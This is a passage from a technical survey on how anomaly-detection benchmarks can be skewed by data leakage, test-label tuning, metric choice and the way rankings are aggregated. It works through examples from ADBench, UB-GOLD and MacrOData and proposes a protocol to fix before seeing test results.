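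The leak affects 12 of the 47 datasets. When the training data is contaminated, an average of 88.5% of test items in these datasets have an exact copy in the training data. The share is higher for smaller datasets. Since 700 of the 1,000 draws go into training, a test item from a dataset of n items has a copy there with a probability of about 1 − e^(−700/n). That gives 60% for the 768 items of Pima and over 99% for the 129 items of wine, close to the 58% and 99% that Bershtman and Cohen measured.

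With clean training, only normal items can have twins, because anomalies never enter the training data. On average, 91.5% of the normal test items have one. This helps detectors based on distance or density, such as kNN and LOF, because a twin lies at distance zero and lowers the normal item's score, while the anomalies keep their high scores.

It is less clear which detectors gain from the leak under contaminated training, which Han and colleagues used for ADBench. Bershtman and Cohen argue that the leak raises the results of distance-based detectors, but they measured only the share of twins, not the effect on ROC AUC. Here anomalies have twins in the training data too. Hepatitis has 80 items, so resampling produces about twelve copies of each, and about nine of them go into training. By default, the kNN detector in the library that ADBench uses scores an item by its distance to the fifth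 neighbour. On Hepatitis it would give most test items, normal or anomalous, a score of zero, which would hurt its result. Detectors that learn from labels have a clearer advantage, because a labelled twin of a test anomaly shows that the item is an anomaly. ADBench compares such detectors with unsupervised ones, and the leak probably inflates the label-based detectors' results on these datasets.

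Checking for this kind of leak takes a few lines of code. After the split, a researcher can count the test rows that are identical to a training row and compare that count with the number of duplicates expected from the raw data. If resampling is the cause, the researcher can use the datasets at their natural size, as Bershtman and Cohen did. Results obtained this way are not comparable with results from the official code, either on the 12 datasets or in any average that includes them.

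Whole time series can also leak from the test set into the training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive of 128 time series classification datasets, which is separate from Wu and Keogh's anomaly archive, and reports 17 datasets in which at least one test series also appears in the training data. These duplicates make up as much as 37% of the test set, in PowerCons, and removing them lowered a classifier's accuracy on several datasets.

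In another 24 datasets, the split of recordings between training and test does not suit the task. One contains muscle signals from five people grasping objects, and all five appear in both the training and test sets. A good result could partly reflect patterns specific to those people, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would recognise another person's grasp. The same applies to a fraud detector trained on other payments by the customers in its test set, and to a safety classifier tested on prompts from the sources it was trained on.

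How to split the data depends on how the detector will be used. A bank monitoring its existing customers should train on their earlier payments and test on their later ones. A bank screening new customers should keep all of each customer's payments in either the training set or the test set.

### Four policies for setting hyperparameters

*Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites an earlier finding that LOF's performance can vary tenfold with the number of neighbours. The best number also depends on the training data. In Bershtman and Cohen's tests, ZEN did better with 5 neighbours than with 50 when trained on clean data (0.860 against 0.852), but worse when trained on contaminated data (0.769 against 0.797). Researchers choose settings in four main ways, each of which tests something different.

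| Policy | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| Default settings | How well does the detector do for someone who installs it and changes nothing? |
| Average over a grid of settings | How well does it do for someone who picks a setting from this grid at random? |
| Best setting on the test labels | How well could it do if the user somehow knew the best setting for each dataset? |
| Unsupervised selection | How well do the detector and a label-free selection rule do together? |

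Han and colleagues used default settings, as did Bershtman and Cohen for most of the existing detectors. Using defaults takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But defaults are sometimes poor choices, and they can hide earlier tuning on the same data. The code for TCCM, a neural detector in Bershtman and Cohen's comparison, comes with a table listing a training length and a batch size for each dataset. They ran the code as supplied, although they write that they tuned no method per dataset.

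Ding and colleagues averaged each detector's results over different hyperparameter settings. For classical detectors they ran every combination in a grid, and for neural ones, which take longer, they drew five combinations at random. Averaging prevents a lucky choice of settings from inflating a result, but the average depends on the grid, and adding poor values to the grid can lower it. Pretrained networks such as OutFormer have no settings for the user to choose, so their results come from the one configuration their developers selected. Having less to choose does benefit users, but the comparison is between a configuration that developers chose carefully and an average that includes bad ones.

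Picking the best setting on the test labels gives an upper bound, which helps show whether a detector fails because of its settings or because it doesn't suit the data. It overestimates performance in use, partly because the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. On a dataset with ten anomalies and many normal items, the ROC AUC of a random ranking varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of ten random rankings averages about 0.64. With 100 anomalies, it averages about 0.54. The gain from luck is smaller in practice because different settings of one detector usually give similar rankings, but it grows with the number of settings tried.

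The evidence on unsupervised selection is mixed. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) cites an evaluation by Ma and colleagues in which rules based only on a detector's own output did not significantly outperform a random choice, and rules that favoured agreement among several detectors did no better than a default Isolation Forest. However, *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) reports average improvements of 58% over LOF's default settings and 66% over Isolation Forest's.

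These results are compatible, because Zhao and Akoglu's method uses labels from other datasets. It records how well many different settings performed on older labelled datasets and uses this record to estimate which would do well on a new one. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), a comparison on battery data, describes a simpler version, which takes the settings with the best average performance on labelled datasets and uses them on unlabelled ones. Anyone testing such a method has to keep near-duplicates of the test datasets out of the older collection. If ADBench's Cardio were in one and Cardiotocography in the other, part of the method's apparent skill would come from already having results on nearly the same data.

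Some users have a few labelled anomalies and can legitimately tune hyperparameters on them, as long as those anomalies stay out of the test set. *Anomaly Detection with Score Distribution Discrimination* (2023) describes a grid search using labelled anomalies for Isolation Forest and one neural detector. Results from such tuning apply to users with similar labels and are too optimistic for everyone else.

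### How unequal tuning favours a new method

Suppose two detectors perform equally well, each with a ROC AUC of 0.70, 0.78 or 0.86 depending on its settings. If the inventor of one reports its best result and runs the other with a default that gives 0.70, the new method appears to be 16 points better. This can happen without cheating, because inventors usually try many versions of their own method while developing it and run older methods once.

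*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) identifies inconsistencies in published results and retests twelve popular methods on five datasets, using one protocol for all. Some methods that had outperformed others in earlier papers did not do so in the new test.

Careful comparisons can have smaller imbalances of this kind. Bershtman and Cohen gave ZEN 50 neighbours and plain kNN 20, citing a range recommended in earlier work. With 20 neighbours, ZEN's result under contamination would have been 0.788 instead of 0.797, still well above kNN's 0.739. They don't report plain kNN with 50. With that many neighbours, the 27 training anomalies in http could no longer have filled the neighbourhood, and a full recovery on that dataset alone would have raised kNN's mean by about two points.

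They also claim that FOCUS, a version of ZEN that retrains part of TabPFN on each dataset, is a good choice for users who don't know whether their training data are clean. FOCUS at least matches the best classical detector on both clean and contaminated data, but they used different settings for each, and a user who doesn't know which kind of data they have can't know which settings to use. When they left only its correction for contamination switched on for clean data, its mean ROC AUC dropped from 0.858 to 0.841, below kNN's 0.851.

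### Choosing a checkpoint by the test labels

Software can save a neural network's state at regular intervals during training, and the researcher must choose which of these checkpoints to test. If the researcher computes the ROC AUC on the test data for every checkpoint and reports the highest, they have used the test labels to choose the model, even though the network never trained on them.

Lu and Yan measured how much this adds for detectors that train only on normal graphs and look for unusual ones, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Their main analysis covers the 12 detectors in UB-GOLD, an existing benchmark, on nine datasets. In each run they held out 20% of the normal training graphs, trained the network to the end and saved checkpoints along the way. They then applied several selection rules to the same run, so only the choice of checkpoint differed.

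| Rule | How it chooses the checkpoint | Points below ORACLE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | highest ROC AUC on the test labels | – |
| LAST | takes the final one | 5.12 (3.97 to 6.24) |
| VAL-NORMAL | lowest mean anomaly score on the held-out normal graphs | 4.13 (3.32 to 4.79) |
| HP-FREE | as VAL-NORMAL, in a separate run with default hyperparameters | 5.66 (4.27 to 6.86) |

The first three rules used hyperparameters that UB-GOLD's developers had tuned on the test labels. Replacing these with defaults lowered performance by another 1.53 points, so on these datasets the choice of checkpoint mattered more than the tuning. In a separate experiment, where normal graphs came from one dataset and anomalies from another, ORACLE's advantage over LAST rose to 9.84 points.

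Choosing a checkpoint with test labels can raise the score because the checkpoint is better or because it happens to do well on those test graphs. To separate the two effects, Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and computed ROC AUC on the other half. They did this for 200 random splits on eight of the datasets. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 2.86 points on the other half. Choosing on the same half used for reporting added another 3.64 points, so a little over half of the total gain came from selecting and reporting on the same graphs. A user without labels can't get even the 2.86 points unless someone finds a label-free rule that picks equally good checkpoints.

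They also shuffled the test labels so the labels had no relation to the graphs. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest ROC AUC still gained 3.80 points over the final checkpoint. This gain is somewhat too high for a direct comparison because they did not apply UB-GOLD's early-stopping rule.

The ranking changed less than the scores. SIGNET and CVTGAD were the two best detectors under ORACLE, LAST and VAL-NORMAL, though they swapped places between rules. Default hyperparameters affected some detectors more than others, with OCGTL falling from 68.8 to 60.1 points and SIGNET losing only 2.3. Rankings are most likely to stay this stable when every detector gets the same treatment. If the inventor of a new method selects its checkpoints by test labels but compares it with rivals whose checkpoints were selected properly, the resulting gap of four or five points is enough to make the new method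 win. For comparison, FOCUS's lead over Isolation Forest in Bershtman and Cohen's contaminated test was 3.6 points. The gap may differ for tabular data, which Lu and Yan did not test. Selecting checkpoints by test labels also favours neural networks in general, since kNN, LOF and Isolation Forest have no checkpoints to choose from.

Using test labels to select checkpoints or hyperparameters appears to be common. Lu and Yan inspected the published code of 14 other projects and found that eight did this and five did not. For the remaining project, they couldn't tell which results the paper reported. UB-GOLD's developers had disclosed that they tuned hyperparameters on the test data and described their results as upper bounds, but their paper does not mention selecting checkpoints. Lu and Yan make no claim about anyone's intentions, or about whether the published numbers came from the code they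 inspected.

A paper that copies results from an earlier one also copies these problems. UB-GOLD treats the larger class as anomalous in five datasets, and Lu and Yan warn that later papers reusing its numbers may treat the smaller class as anomalous instead. A bug in two other UB-GOLD tasks trained detectors on the class that counted as anomalous in the test.

### A protocol to fix before seeing any test result

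Researchers should write down and date the following decisions before they compute any results on test labels. If they have to change a decision later, they should report results from before and after the change.

1. **Training data.** State whether the intended user will have clean or contaminated data. If nobody knows, run both, with the same test items and without telling any detector which case it faces.
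2. **Splits.** Choose the unit that must stay on one side, such as a customer, a patient or a machine. If the detector will score future items, split by date. Fix the number of splits and their random seeds.
3. **Order of operations.** Split before any resampling with replacement. Fit scaling, column selection and the filling of missing values on the training part only. Then count the test rows that also occur in the training data.
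4. **Scoring.** Have each detector score test items from what it learned in training. If one needs the whole test batch, say so and keep the batch's anomaly share realistic.
5. **Hyperparameters.** Choose one policy for all detectors, including the new one. List the settings each may use, and allow the same number of trials or the same computing time. Report the best result on test labels only as an upper bound, in a separate column.
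6. **Checkpoints and score direction.** Take the final checkpoint or select one on held-out normal items. Fix in advance whether a high score means unusual, because flipping the sign after seeing the results turns a ROC AUC of 0.3 into 0.7.
7. **Thresholds.** If the comparison needs decisions as well as scores, set the thresholds without test data. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, did so for data from cloud services. They write that most existing evaluations either tune this step implicitly on the test data or assume that the distribution of the data stays stable.
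8. **Failures.** Decide what happens when a detector crashes, returns infinite scores or takes too long. Bershtman and Cohen met all three problems, and one of their detectors finished only 44 of the 47 datasets. Leaving out the datasets on which a detector fails can improve its average.
9. **Custody of the labels.** Where possible, let someone else hold the test labels and compute the results. Ding and colleagues keep the labels of 200 datasets private for this purpose. If that isn't practical, publish the score of every item and the results of every run, so that others can check which rule produced the reported numbers.

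## Choosing the performance measure

Once the detectors have scored the test items, the researcher has to reduce each list of scores to one number for the results table. Five measures are common, and different measures can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

### What five common measures reward

Suppose a test set of 1,000 items contains ten anomalies. Detector A ranks five of them first and puts the other five behind half of the normal items. Detector B ranks 100 normal items first, followed by all ten anomalies.

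| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| AP | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Precision among the top 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | 50% | 0% |
| Detection rate at a 15% false positive rate | 50% | 100% |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.67 | 0.17 |

ROC AUC gives every pair of an anomaly and a normal item the same weight, so moving an anomaly up past 100 normal items raises the score equally at the top and in the middle of the list. It suits a first screening followed by a cheap second test, where missing an anomaly is worse than checking a hundred extra items. It is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows how the detector will be used.

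*AP* depends mostly on the top of the list. It suits investigators who work down from the highest score and stop at a point that varies from day to day.

*Precision among the top k* is the fraction of the k highest-scoring items that are anomalies. A fraud team that can review 50 payments a day should set k to 50. If a test set has only ten anomalies, even a perfect detector reaches just 20% at that k.

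*Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate* is the share of anomalies caught when the threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags a fixed share of normal items. It suits automatic actions such as blocking a payment, where the bank can decide how many honest customers it is willing to block. The threshold is imprecise if the test set is small, since a 1% limit on 1,000 normal items depends on only the ten that score as most anomalous.

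*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (also called the detection rate) at one threshold. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of anomalies detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of anomalies missed. A false alarm therefore counts equally with a missed anomaly, though the two are rarely equally bad for a user. F1 makes sense when they are about equally bad and the researcher wants to include the choice of threshold in the comparison.

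### How precision depends on the anomaly share

Let d be the detection rate, f the false positive rate and s the anomaly share. Among N items there are sN anomalies, of which the detector flags dsN. It also flags f(1 − s)N of the (1 − s)N normal items. Precision is the anomalies' share of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = ds / (ds + f(1 − s))

The table applies this to 10,000 items and a detector that catches 80% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5%.

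| Anomaly share | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The detector is the same in every row. To keep its precision at 64% when only 1% of items are anomalies, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.45%.

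AP and precision among the top k vary with the share of anomalies for the same reason, so an AP of 0.6 on one dataset and 0.3 on another is no evidence that the second dataset is harder. Adding datasets with many anomalies also tends to raise a collection's mean AP, even if the detectors separate anomalies from normal points no better in those datasets than in the others.

The chance level varies too. For a random ranking of N items with a anomalies, the expected AP is

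[H + (a − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)] / N, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With 600 anomalies among 6,000 items, this gives 0.101, close to the anomaly share of 0.1. With six anomalies, it gives 0.0024, more than twice the share of 0.001. F1 also has a chance level, because flagging every item gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the anomaly share s. The resulting F1 is 2s/(1 + s), which is 0.18 when 10% of items are anomalies and 0.02 when 1% are.

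One possible remedy is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this correction as standard for comparing clusterings. It puts chance at zero on every dataset but leaves most of the gap between datasets with different anomaly rates. In the example above, the corrected precision is still 0.60 with 10% anomalies and 0.13 with 1%.

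A better remedy is to report detection rates at several false positive rates. These detection rates don't depend on the anomaly share, and readers can put their own share into the formula. Researchers can also compute AP or F1 for every dataset at one common share. Both approaches assume that the detector would give the same scores at another share, which may be false if it trains on contaminated data or scores the test items as a batch.

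Changing the share of anomalies can change which detector has the higher best F1. With 1% anomalies, detector A's best F1 is 0.67 and detector B's is 0.17. If 10% of the items were anomalies and each detector separated them from normal items as well as before, A's best F1 would still be 0.67, but B's would be 0.69.

### Raising F1 without improving the detector

In *Anomaly Detection*, Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) showed how far a researcher could exploit this dependence. They trained a one-class SVM with default settings on only the normal items from each of three datasets, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Their first protocol holds out 20% of all items for testing and sets the threshold on the training part. The second moves the training part's anomalies into the test set, since the model trains only on normal items, and flags as many test items as the test set has anomalies.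 The third shrinks the held-out part to 5%, which removes normal items from the test set but no anomalies. The fourth also picks the threshold with the highest F1 on the test labels.

The table gives their results on kddcup, a network traffic dataset in which the normal connections serve as the anomalies. The second and third columns are calculated from the dataset's anomaly share of 19.7%.

| Protocol | Anomalies in test set | F1 from flagging everything | F1 | AP | ROC AUC |
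|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split, 20% held out | 20% | 0.33 | 0.102 | 0.299 | 0.736 |
| Training anomalies moved to test | 55% | 0.71 | 0.762 | 0.653 | 0.735 |
| Same, 5% held out | 83% | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.735 |
| Same, best threshold | 83% | 0.91 | 0.971 | 0.873 | 0.737 |

On kddcup, F1 rises from 0.10 under the first protocol to 0.97 under the last, while ROC AUC stays at about 0.74. Flagging every item under the last protocol would give an F1 of 0.91. On the other two datasets, F1 rises from about 0.45 to between 0.80 and 0.89, and ROC AUC changes by at most one point. By F1, kddcup looks the hardest of the three datasets under the first protocol and the easiest under the others.

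Readers can sometimes spot one of these choices in a published table. If precision, recall and F1 are all equal, the researchers almost certainly flagged exactly as many items as there were anomalies, because the number of false alarms then equals the number of missed anomalies. They probably took that number from the test labels. It also helps to check which class counts as positive, because some papers compute F1 for the normal class. With 1% anomalies, a detector that flags nothing then scores 0.995.

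Fourure and colleagues recommend moving the training anomalies into the test set and reporting only ROC AUC. Moving the anomalies is good advice for clean training, and on the thyroid dataset it cut the standard deviation of ROC AUC from 0.027 to 0.005. Reporting only ROC AUC makes papers easier to compare, but it hides how many false alarms a detector raises for each anomaly it catches, which is what a user most needs to know. The detector in the earlier example has the same ROC AUC whether 10% or 0.1% of items are anomalies, but it raises about one false alarm for every two anomalies it catches in the first case and about sixty for every anomaly it catches in the second.

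### Point adjustment in time series

An anomaly in a time series often lasts for many time steps, and a single alert during it may be enough for an operator to act. For this reason, Xu and colleagues introduced *point adjustment* in 2018. If a detector flags any time step in an anomalous segment, the researcher counts every time step in that segment as detected, then computes precision, recall and F1. Each time step flagged outside the segments still counts as a separate false alarm.

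However, a random detector can easily hit a long anomalous segment at least once. In a series of 1,000 moments with one anomalous segment of 100, a detector that flags each moment with a probability of 2% flags on average two moments inside the segment and 18 outside.

| | Caught | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 2 | 18 | 98 | 0.03 |
| With adjustment | 100 | 18 | 0 | 0.92 |

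The chance of hitting the segment at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Researchers often choose the threshold using the test labels, which makes the hit certain. They set the threshold at the highest score in the segment. On average, only about nine of the 900 normal moments score higher, so F1 is about 0.96. If the segment lasted only five moments, about 166 normal moments would exceed its highest score, and F1 would typically be below 0.1.

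*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on five widely used datasets by comparing random scores with seven published detectors, using the best-performing threshold for each.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best of seven, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 | Best of seven, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
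| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, where anomalous segments last 90 moments on average, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets.

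The plain F1 values for random scores are almost exactly what flagging everything would give. On MSL, where 10.5% of moments are anomalous, flagging everything gives 0.190, so the best published detector's 0.217 is only a small improvement. Kim and colleagues also tried two trivial detectors, one using the size of the recent sensor readings and the other the error of an untrained neural network. Six of the seven published detectors each beat both trivial detectors on at most one of the five datasets. Kim and colleagues write that the seventh, GDN, beat both on all five, but their results show it behind on MSL (0.217 against 0.239).

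### Replacements for point adjustment

The idea behind point adjustment is sound when operators need only one alert per fault, but the method wrongly credits the detector with 100 correct alerts when it raised two. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that computing precision before the adjustment would avoid this error. In the example, precision would then be 2 out of 20 and recall 100%, for an F1 of 0.18. Reporting the share of segments detected and the number of false alarms per day would be even clearer.

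Researchers have proposed several other measures:

- *PA%K*, from Kim and colleagues, adjusts a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. At K = 20, the random detector in the example would almost never qualify.
- *Range-based precision and recall* take into account whether the detector found a segment, how much of it, which part, and in how many pieces. The researcher has to choose the weights.
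- *Affiliation precision and recall* depend on the distance in time between each alert and the nearest anomaly, so near misses earn credit.
- *VUS* (volume under the surface) adds a buffer around each segment, where alerts earn partial credit. It averages the area under the curve over many buffer lengths, using either the ROC curve (VUS-ROC) or the precision-recall curve (VUS-PR).

The buffers are useful because people who label data disagree about where an anomaly starts, and many detectors react slightly early or late. VUS-PR is the main measure for TSB-AD, and Park and Kang used it in their comparison without point adjustment.

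In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could still score well on these measures. Lyu ran 41 such detectors, including random noise and random walks, on each of the 250 series in Wu and Keogh's UCR archive. The table gives the share of series on which the best of them scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
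|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AP | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The replacement measures work well when a researcher reports a single attempt. Reporting the best of several is much riskier with affiliation F1 and ROC AUC. Each UCR series has only one anomalous segment, so a high ROC AUC by chance is as likely as on a dataset with very few anomalies. The AP of a random attempt stays near the anomaly share, which is typically 0.34% in this archive. Affiliation F1 is so lenient that a single random attempt typically scores 0.68.

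The 90% criterion also makes AP look somewhat safer, relative to ROC AUC, than it is. The best real detector typically has a ROC AUC of 0.99 and chance is 0.50, so a random detector meets the criterion by covering about 80% of the distance from chance to the best detector. For AP, where the typical values are 0.51 and 0.01, it needs to cover about 90%. The advantage of AP and VUS-PR was also smaller on the NAB data, where the best of 41 attempts met the criterion for VUS-PR on 25% of series.

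VUS-PR can itself overrate detectors, because a longer buffer gives credit to more random alerts. Sylligardos and colleagues report that a random score's average VUS-PR on TSB-AD rises from 0.03 without a buffer to 0.16 when buffers extend to 128 moments. Their alternative, AutoVUS, sets the buffer for each anomaly and detector according to how much it improves the result beyond chance, which reduces the random score's average to 0.04. In one of their examples, VUS-PR ranks the detector SAND above LOF (0.689 against 0.608), though SAND's scores fluctuate across the whole series and cause a false alarm. AutoVUS reverses the order, with 0.261 for SAND and 0.605 for LOF. The example is persuasive, but independent tests would be more convincing, because Sylligardos and colleagues selected it to illustrate their own measure and one of them also helped to develop VUS and TSB-AD.

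### Why the choice may hardly change a ranking

In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) found that switching between ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve changed rankings less than switching datasets did. This is compatible with the earlier finding for several reasons.

Rare anomalies lower every detector's AP on a dataset, much as greater difficulty does, so the detectors' ranking often stays the same. The inflated F1 values on kddcup would mislead someone comparing them with another paper's results, but would do less harm in a comparison that used one protocol throughout.

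The study also averaged each ranking over many datasets, usually 100. On one dataset AP may favour the detector that finds a few anomalies with certainty, and on another it may agree with ROC AUC. These differences partly cancel in the average but can matter a lot on individual series. Lyu found that measures mostly agreed on the overall order of six detectors, but on 63% of series even the measures Lyu recommends disagreed on the top detector.

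A detector's rank can depend on the measure even after averaging over many datasets, because averaging does not remove consistent differences between measures. In Park and Kang's comparison on 350 single-variable series, a version of principal component analysis that works on short windows ranked third by AP and eleventh by ROC AUC. Their method ranked first on all six measures, so the choice of measure did not affect their main claim.

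The study compared only these two measures, and neither uses a threshold. A finding that they differ little does not extend to F1 with thresholds chosen on the test labels, or to point adjustment, under which random scores outperformed seven published detectors. It also does not help a fraud team that can review only ten of 1,000 payments, if detector A finds five frauds among its ten and detector B finds none.

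## Combining results and testing differences across datasets

A results table for 14 detectors and 57 datasets has 798 cells, too many for a reader to pick out the best detector by eye. The researcher has to condense each detector's column into one number, then test whether the differences between those numbers could be due to chance.

### Mean score, mean rank, win rate, Elo and rescaled score

*Mean score* is the average of a detector's column. It doesn't change when someone adds another detector to the table, but one dataset with a huge gap can decide the result, as http did for Isolation Forest and kNN.

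*Mean rank* is a detector's rank within each dataset (1 is best, and ties share the average of their positions), averaged over all datasets. No single dataset can dominate the average, but a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40.

Mean score and mean rank can favor different detectors. On clean training data in Bershtman and Cohen's comparison, FOCUS had the highest mean ROC AUC, just under a point above kNN, but kNN had the better mean rank (4.4 against 4.9). FOCUS beat kNN by 8.5 points on ALOI and 7.5 on letter, while kNN often led by less than a point.

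*Win rate* is the share of a detector's pairwise comparisons with other detectors that it wins, with ties counting half. With k detectors it equals (k − mean rank)/(k − 1), so it orders the detectors the same way as mean rank and adds no information.

*Rescaled score* gives the best detector on each dataset a 1, the worst a 0, and the others a value based on where their scores fall between those two. This keeps the relative size of the gaps, but the value depends on how bad the worst detector is. If three detectors score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, the middle one gets a rescaled score of 0.80. Adding a fourth detector that scores 0.40 raises that rescaled score to 0.96.

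*Elo* is a rating system from chess. Every detector starts with the same rating and is compared with every other detector on each dataset. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating.

For MacrOData, Ding and colleagues report all of these except the mean score. They also report Champion Delta, the share of a detector's error that the best detector on the same dataset avoided. Lower values are better. The table shows six of their 14 detectors, with AP as the underlying measure. EGMM is an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, and TabPFN-OD is the adaptation of TabPFN that predicts each column from the others.

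| Detector | Mean rank | Win rate | Elo | Rescaled AP | Champion Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.84 | 0.69 | 1355 | 0.854 | 0.29 |
| EGMM | 4.88 | 0.68 | 1535 | 0.833 | 0.34 |
| TabPFN-OD | 5.22 | 0.66 | 1604 | 0.822 | 0.26 |
| LOF | 6.20 | 0.58 | 1265 | 0.773 | 0.44 |
| kNN | 6.68 | 0.55 | 1036 | 0.766 | 0.45 |
| One-class SVM | 8.15 | 0.44 | 370 | 0.724 | 0.52 |

OutFormer is best by mean rank, win rate and rescaled AP, and TabPFN-OD is best by Elo and Champion Delta. TabPFN-OD's lead on Champion Delta comes from the synthetic datasets, since OutFormer does better on both real collections. The Elo result is harder to explain, because a lead of 249 points should mean that TabPFN-OD beats OutFormer in about 81% of their contests, yet OutFormer has the better mean rank.

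The ratings for the separate collections suggest an explanation.

| Detector | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 1180 | 1039 | 1356 | 1355 |
| EGMM | 1135 | 1195 | 1538 | 1535 |
| TabPFN-OD | 929 | 877 | 1601 | 1604 |
| One-class SVM | 1180 | 1127 | 370 | 370 |

Each of the 14 detectors has a combined rating within three points of its SynBench rating. The roughly 1,600 real datasets seem to have had no effect on the combined rating.

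This can happen because Elo processes contests in sequence and gives older ones less and less weight. Ding and colleagues start all ratings at 1000 and award 16 points for a win over an equally rated opponent. When ratings are close, a detector's 13 contests on one dataset remove nearly half of any lead or deficit it had before. If SynBench came last, results from before its 800 datasets would no longer affect the final ratings, which would depend mostly on the last few SynBench datasets. The run may have ended with the SynBench datasets that have broken or reversed causal links, because TabPFN-OD, EGMM and OutFormer finish in the same order by Elo as by mean rank on those datasets.

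Elo ratings give less weight to older results, which is useful in chess because players improve and decline. Datasets have no natural order, so a comparison should average the ratings over many random orders or fit them to all contests at once. The published Elo ratings are poor evidence that TabPFN-OD is the best detector on MacrOData.

### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Most comparisons that report mean ranks test them with a procedure that Janez Demšar proposed in 2006. It starts with the Friedman test, whose null hypothesis is that the detectors perform equally, so every order of the detectors is equally likely on every dataset. If the researcher rejects this hypothesis, they use the Nemenyi test to find which detectors differ.

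Suppose we test five detectors on ten datasets, and they rank in one order on six and in another order on the other four.

| Detector | Rank on six datasets | Rank on four datasets | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

For N datasets and k detectors with mean ranks R, the Friedman statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4].

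The statistic grows as the mean ranks spread out. The squared mean ranks add up to 50.2, and subtracting 5 × 36/4 = 45 leaves 5.2. The factor in front is 120/30 = 4, so the statistic is 20.8. If the detectors were equally good, the statistic would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, based on the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. We therefore reject the null hypothesis.

The Nemenyi test then treats two detectors as different if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

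CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

The value of q comes from a table and grows with the number of detectors because there are more pairs to compare. For five detectors at the 5% level it is 2.73, so the critical difference is 2.73 × √(30/60) = 1.93. B is significantly better than D and E, and A and C are significantly better than E. No other pairs differ significantly, including A and B.

Researchers usually draw this as a *critical difference diagram*. Each detector has a mark at its mean rank on a horizontal line, with the best at the left or right end depending on the software. Thick bars join detectors that the test could not separate. In the example, one bar would join B, A and C, a second would join A, C and D, and a third would join D and E. Overlapping bars are normal. Here, A shares one bar with B and another with D, although B and D differ significantly. A shared bar does not show that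 two detectors are equally good, because the comparison may have had too few datasets to detect a difference.

For 14 detectors, q is about 3.35, which gives a critical difference of 2.6 ranks with ADBench's 57 datasets and 0.40 with MacrOData's 2,446. If the mean ranks in Ding and colleagues' table had come from 57 datasets, the test could not have separated OutFormer from kNN, which is 1.84 ranks behind. With 2,446 datasets, it separates OutFormer from every detector except EGMM and TabPFN-OD. TabPFN-OD is 0.38 ranks behind, just under the critical difference.

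The formula for the critical difference assumes that the datasets are independent. For the eight detectors that Emmott and colleagues tested, it gives 0.07 ranks if we count all 25,685 datasets and 2.4 ranks if we count only the 19 sources they came from. The datasets overlap, so 0.07 is far too small.

### How other detectors change the result

In the example with five detectors, B has a better mean rank than A, 1.6 against 2.6. If the researcher had tested only A and B, with the same scores, A would have ranked first on six datasets and second on four, giving it the better mean rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Adding C, D and E reverses the order because they finish between B and A on the four datasets where B beats A. A therefore ranks four places below B on those datasets, but only one place above B on the other six.

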